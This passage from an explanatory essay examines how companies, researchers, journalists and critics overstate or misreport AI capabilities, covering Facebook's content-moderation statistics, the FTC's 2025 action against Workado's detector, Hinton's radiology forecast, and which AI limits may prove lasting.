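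Confidence in AI can also reduce the pressure for regulation. At a House subcommittee hearing in 2019, chairman Max Rose summed up social media companies' message to Congress as "AI's got this", according to the U.S. Congress transcript. The companies were still claiming that they took down 99 per cent of terrorist content. In January 2024, Zuckerberg told the Senate that AI tools automatically detected 99 per cent of the content Meta removed, TIME reported.

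Companies that sell AI have similar incentives, and regulators have punished some of them for exaggerating. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose text. The agency said the developers had trained the underlying model to classify academic writing, while Workado marketed the tool for much wider use. Workado settled, and the final order that August barred it from making such claims without reliable evidence. The 98 per cent figure might have been reasonable for academic writing, but customers would have needed to know that it applied only there.

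Researchers benefit from impressive results too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most AI papers claim some advance, but that none of 400 recent papers from leading conferences described its methods fully enough for others to verify the work. Bold forecasts also attract attention and have few consequences for the forecaster if they fail. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Six years later, AI was nowhere near replacing them, and Hinton denied having predicted that it would. Part of the mistake was to treat reading scans as a radiologist's whole job.

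News organisations often repeat such claims. Narayanan and Kapoor blame shrinking newsrooms, where journalists are tempted to rewrite press releases. Kissane found that several outlets had misreported Facebook's proactive rate in 2020. Ars Technica, for example, wrote that algorithms caught about 95 per cent of hate speech on Facebook before anyone could report it, but the figure covers only the hate speech that Facebook removes. These journalists may not have meant to exaggerate, since leaving out that qualification makes a sentence shorter and more striking.

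Critics can make the same kind of mistake. Rochefort and Rogoff say Facebook claimed to remove 95 per cent of the posts "that its systems identify as hate speech". Facebook actually claimed that, of the posts it removed, it found 95 per cent before users reported them.

### Failures that spread and limits that fell

A striking failure can mislead people as much as a striking success. One of the best-known stories from the leaked documents is that Facebook's AI could not consistently tell cockfights from car crashes, which puzzled its researchers for weeks. Fox Business, The Next Web's *Facebook wants you to believe its AI is working against hate speech* (2021) and ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021) all repeated it. The story doesn't show how often the software made this mistake.

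Even a very accurate system will make mistakes that critics can cite. If it is right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 5,000 decisions is about 99 per cent. A large platform makes that many decisions very quickly, and people are much more likely to share a ridiculous removal than a sensible one. A single failure can still matter if the harm is serious, as it was for the father who lost his Google account.

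People also mistake the limits of current software for permanent ones. The senior Facebook engineer who wrote about hate speech in 2019 thought the company "possibly never will have" a model that could catch even a majority of harmful posts, particularly in sensitive areas. Six years later, Facebook reported to the EU that its automated moderation caught just over half of violations, and Gemini caught a larger share on Bluesky, though with many false positives. These results suggest that "never" was much too pessimistic for harmful posts in general, but neither is specific to hate speech, so the engineer may still be right about the hardest cases.

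Zuckerberg's 2018 forecast for hate speech has held up better than his critics might have expected. The five to ten years he gave run until 2028, and by 2026 Meta was reporting tests in which AI made fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Hate speech remains difficult, however, especially outside the best-supported languages. Even if the forecast proves right, it doesn't justify the figures Facebook was publishing in 2018, which gave a misleading account of what its software did at the time.

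In his 2015 essay, Brooks was right that better chess programs would not bring machines closer to a human understanding of chess, but software has since overcome some of the limits he described. Image software can now locate a baby in a picture, and general-purpose models can discuss how the parts of a picture fit together. Brooks did not call these limits permanent. He said that nobody knew how hard they would be to overcome, and recalled that many researchers had once been sure that backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, had no future. He wrote that "they were wrong," although it took thirty years to find out.

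Other limits may last longer because the necessary information is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a competition in which hundreds of researchers used more than 10,000 pieces of data about children to predict how their lives would turn out. The best AI methods did barely better than a simple formula using four facts about each child. No model could have predicted which parent was about to lose a job. Better software may extract more from the same data, but it can't recover facts that nobody recorded or that had not yet happened.
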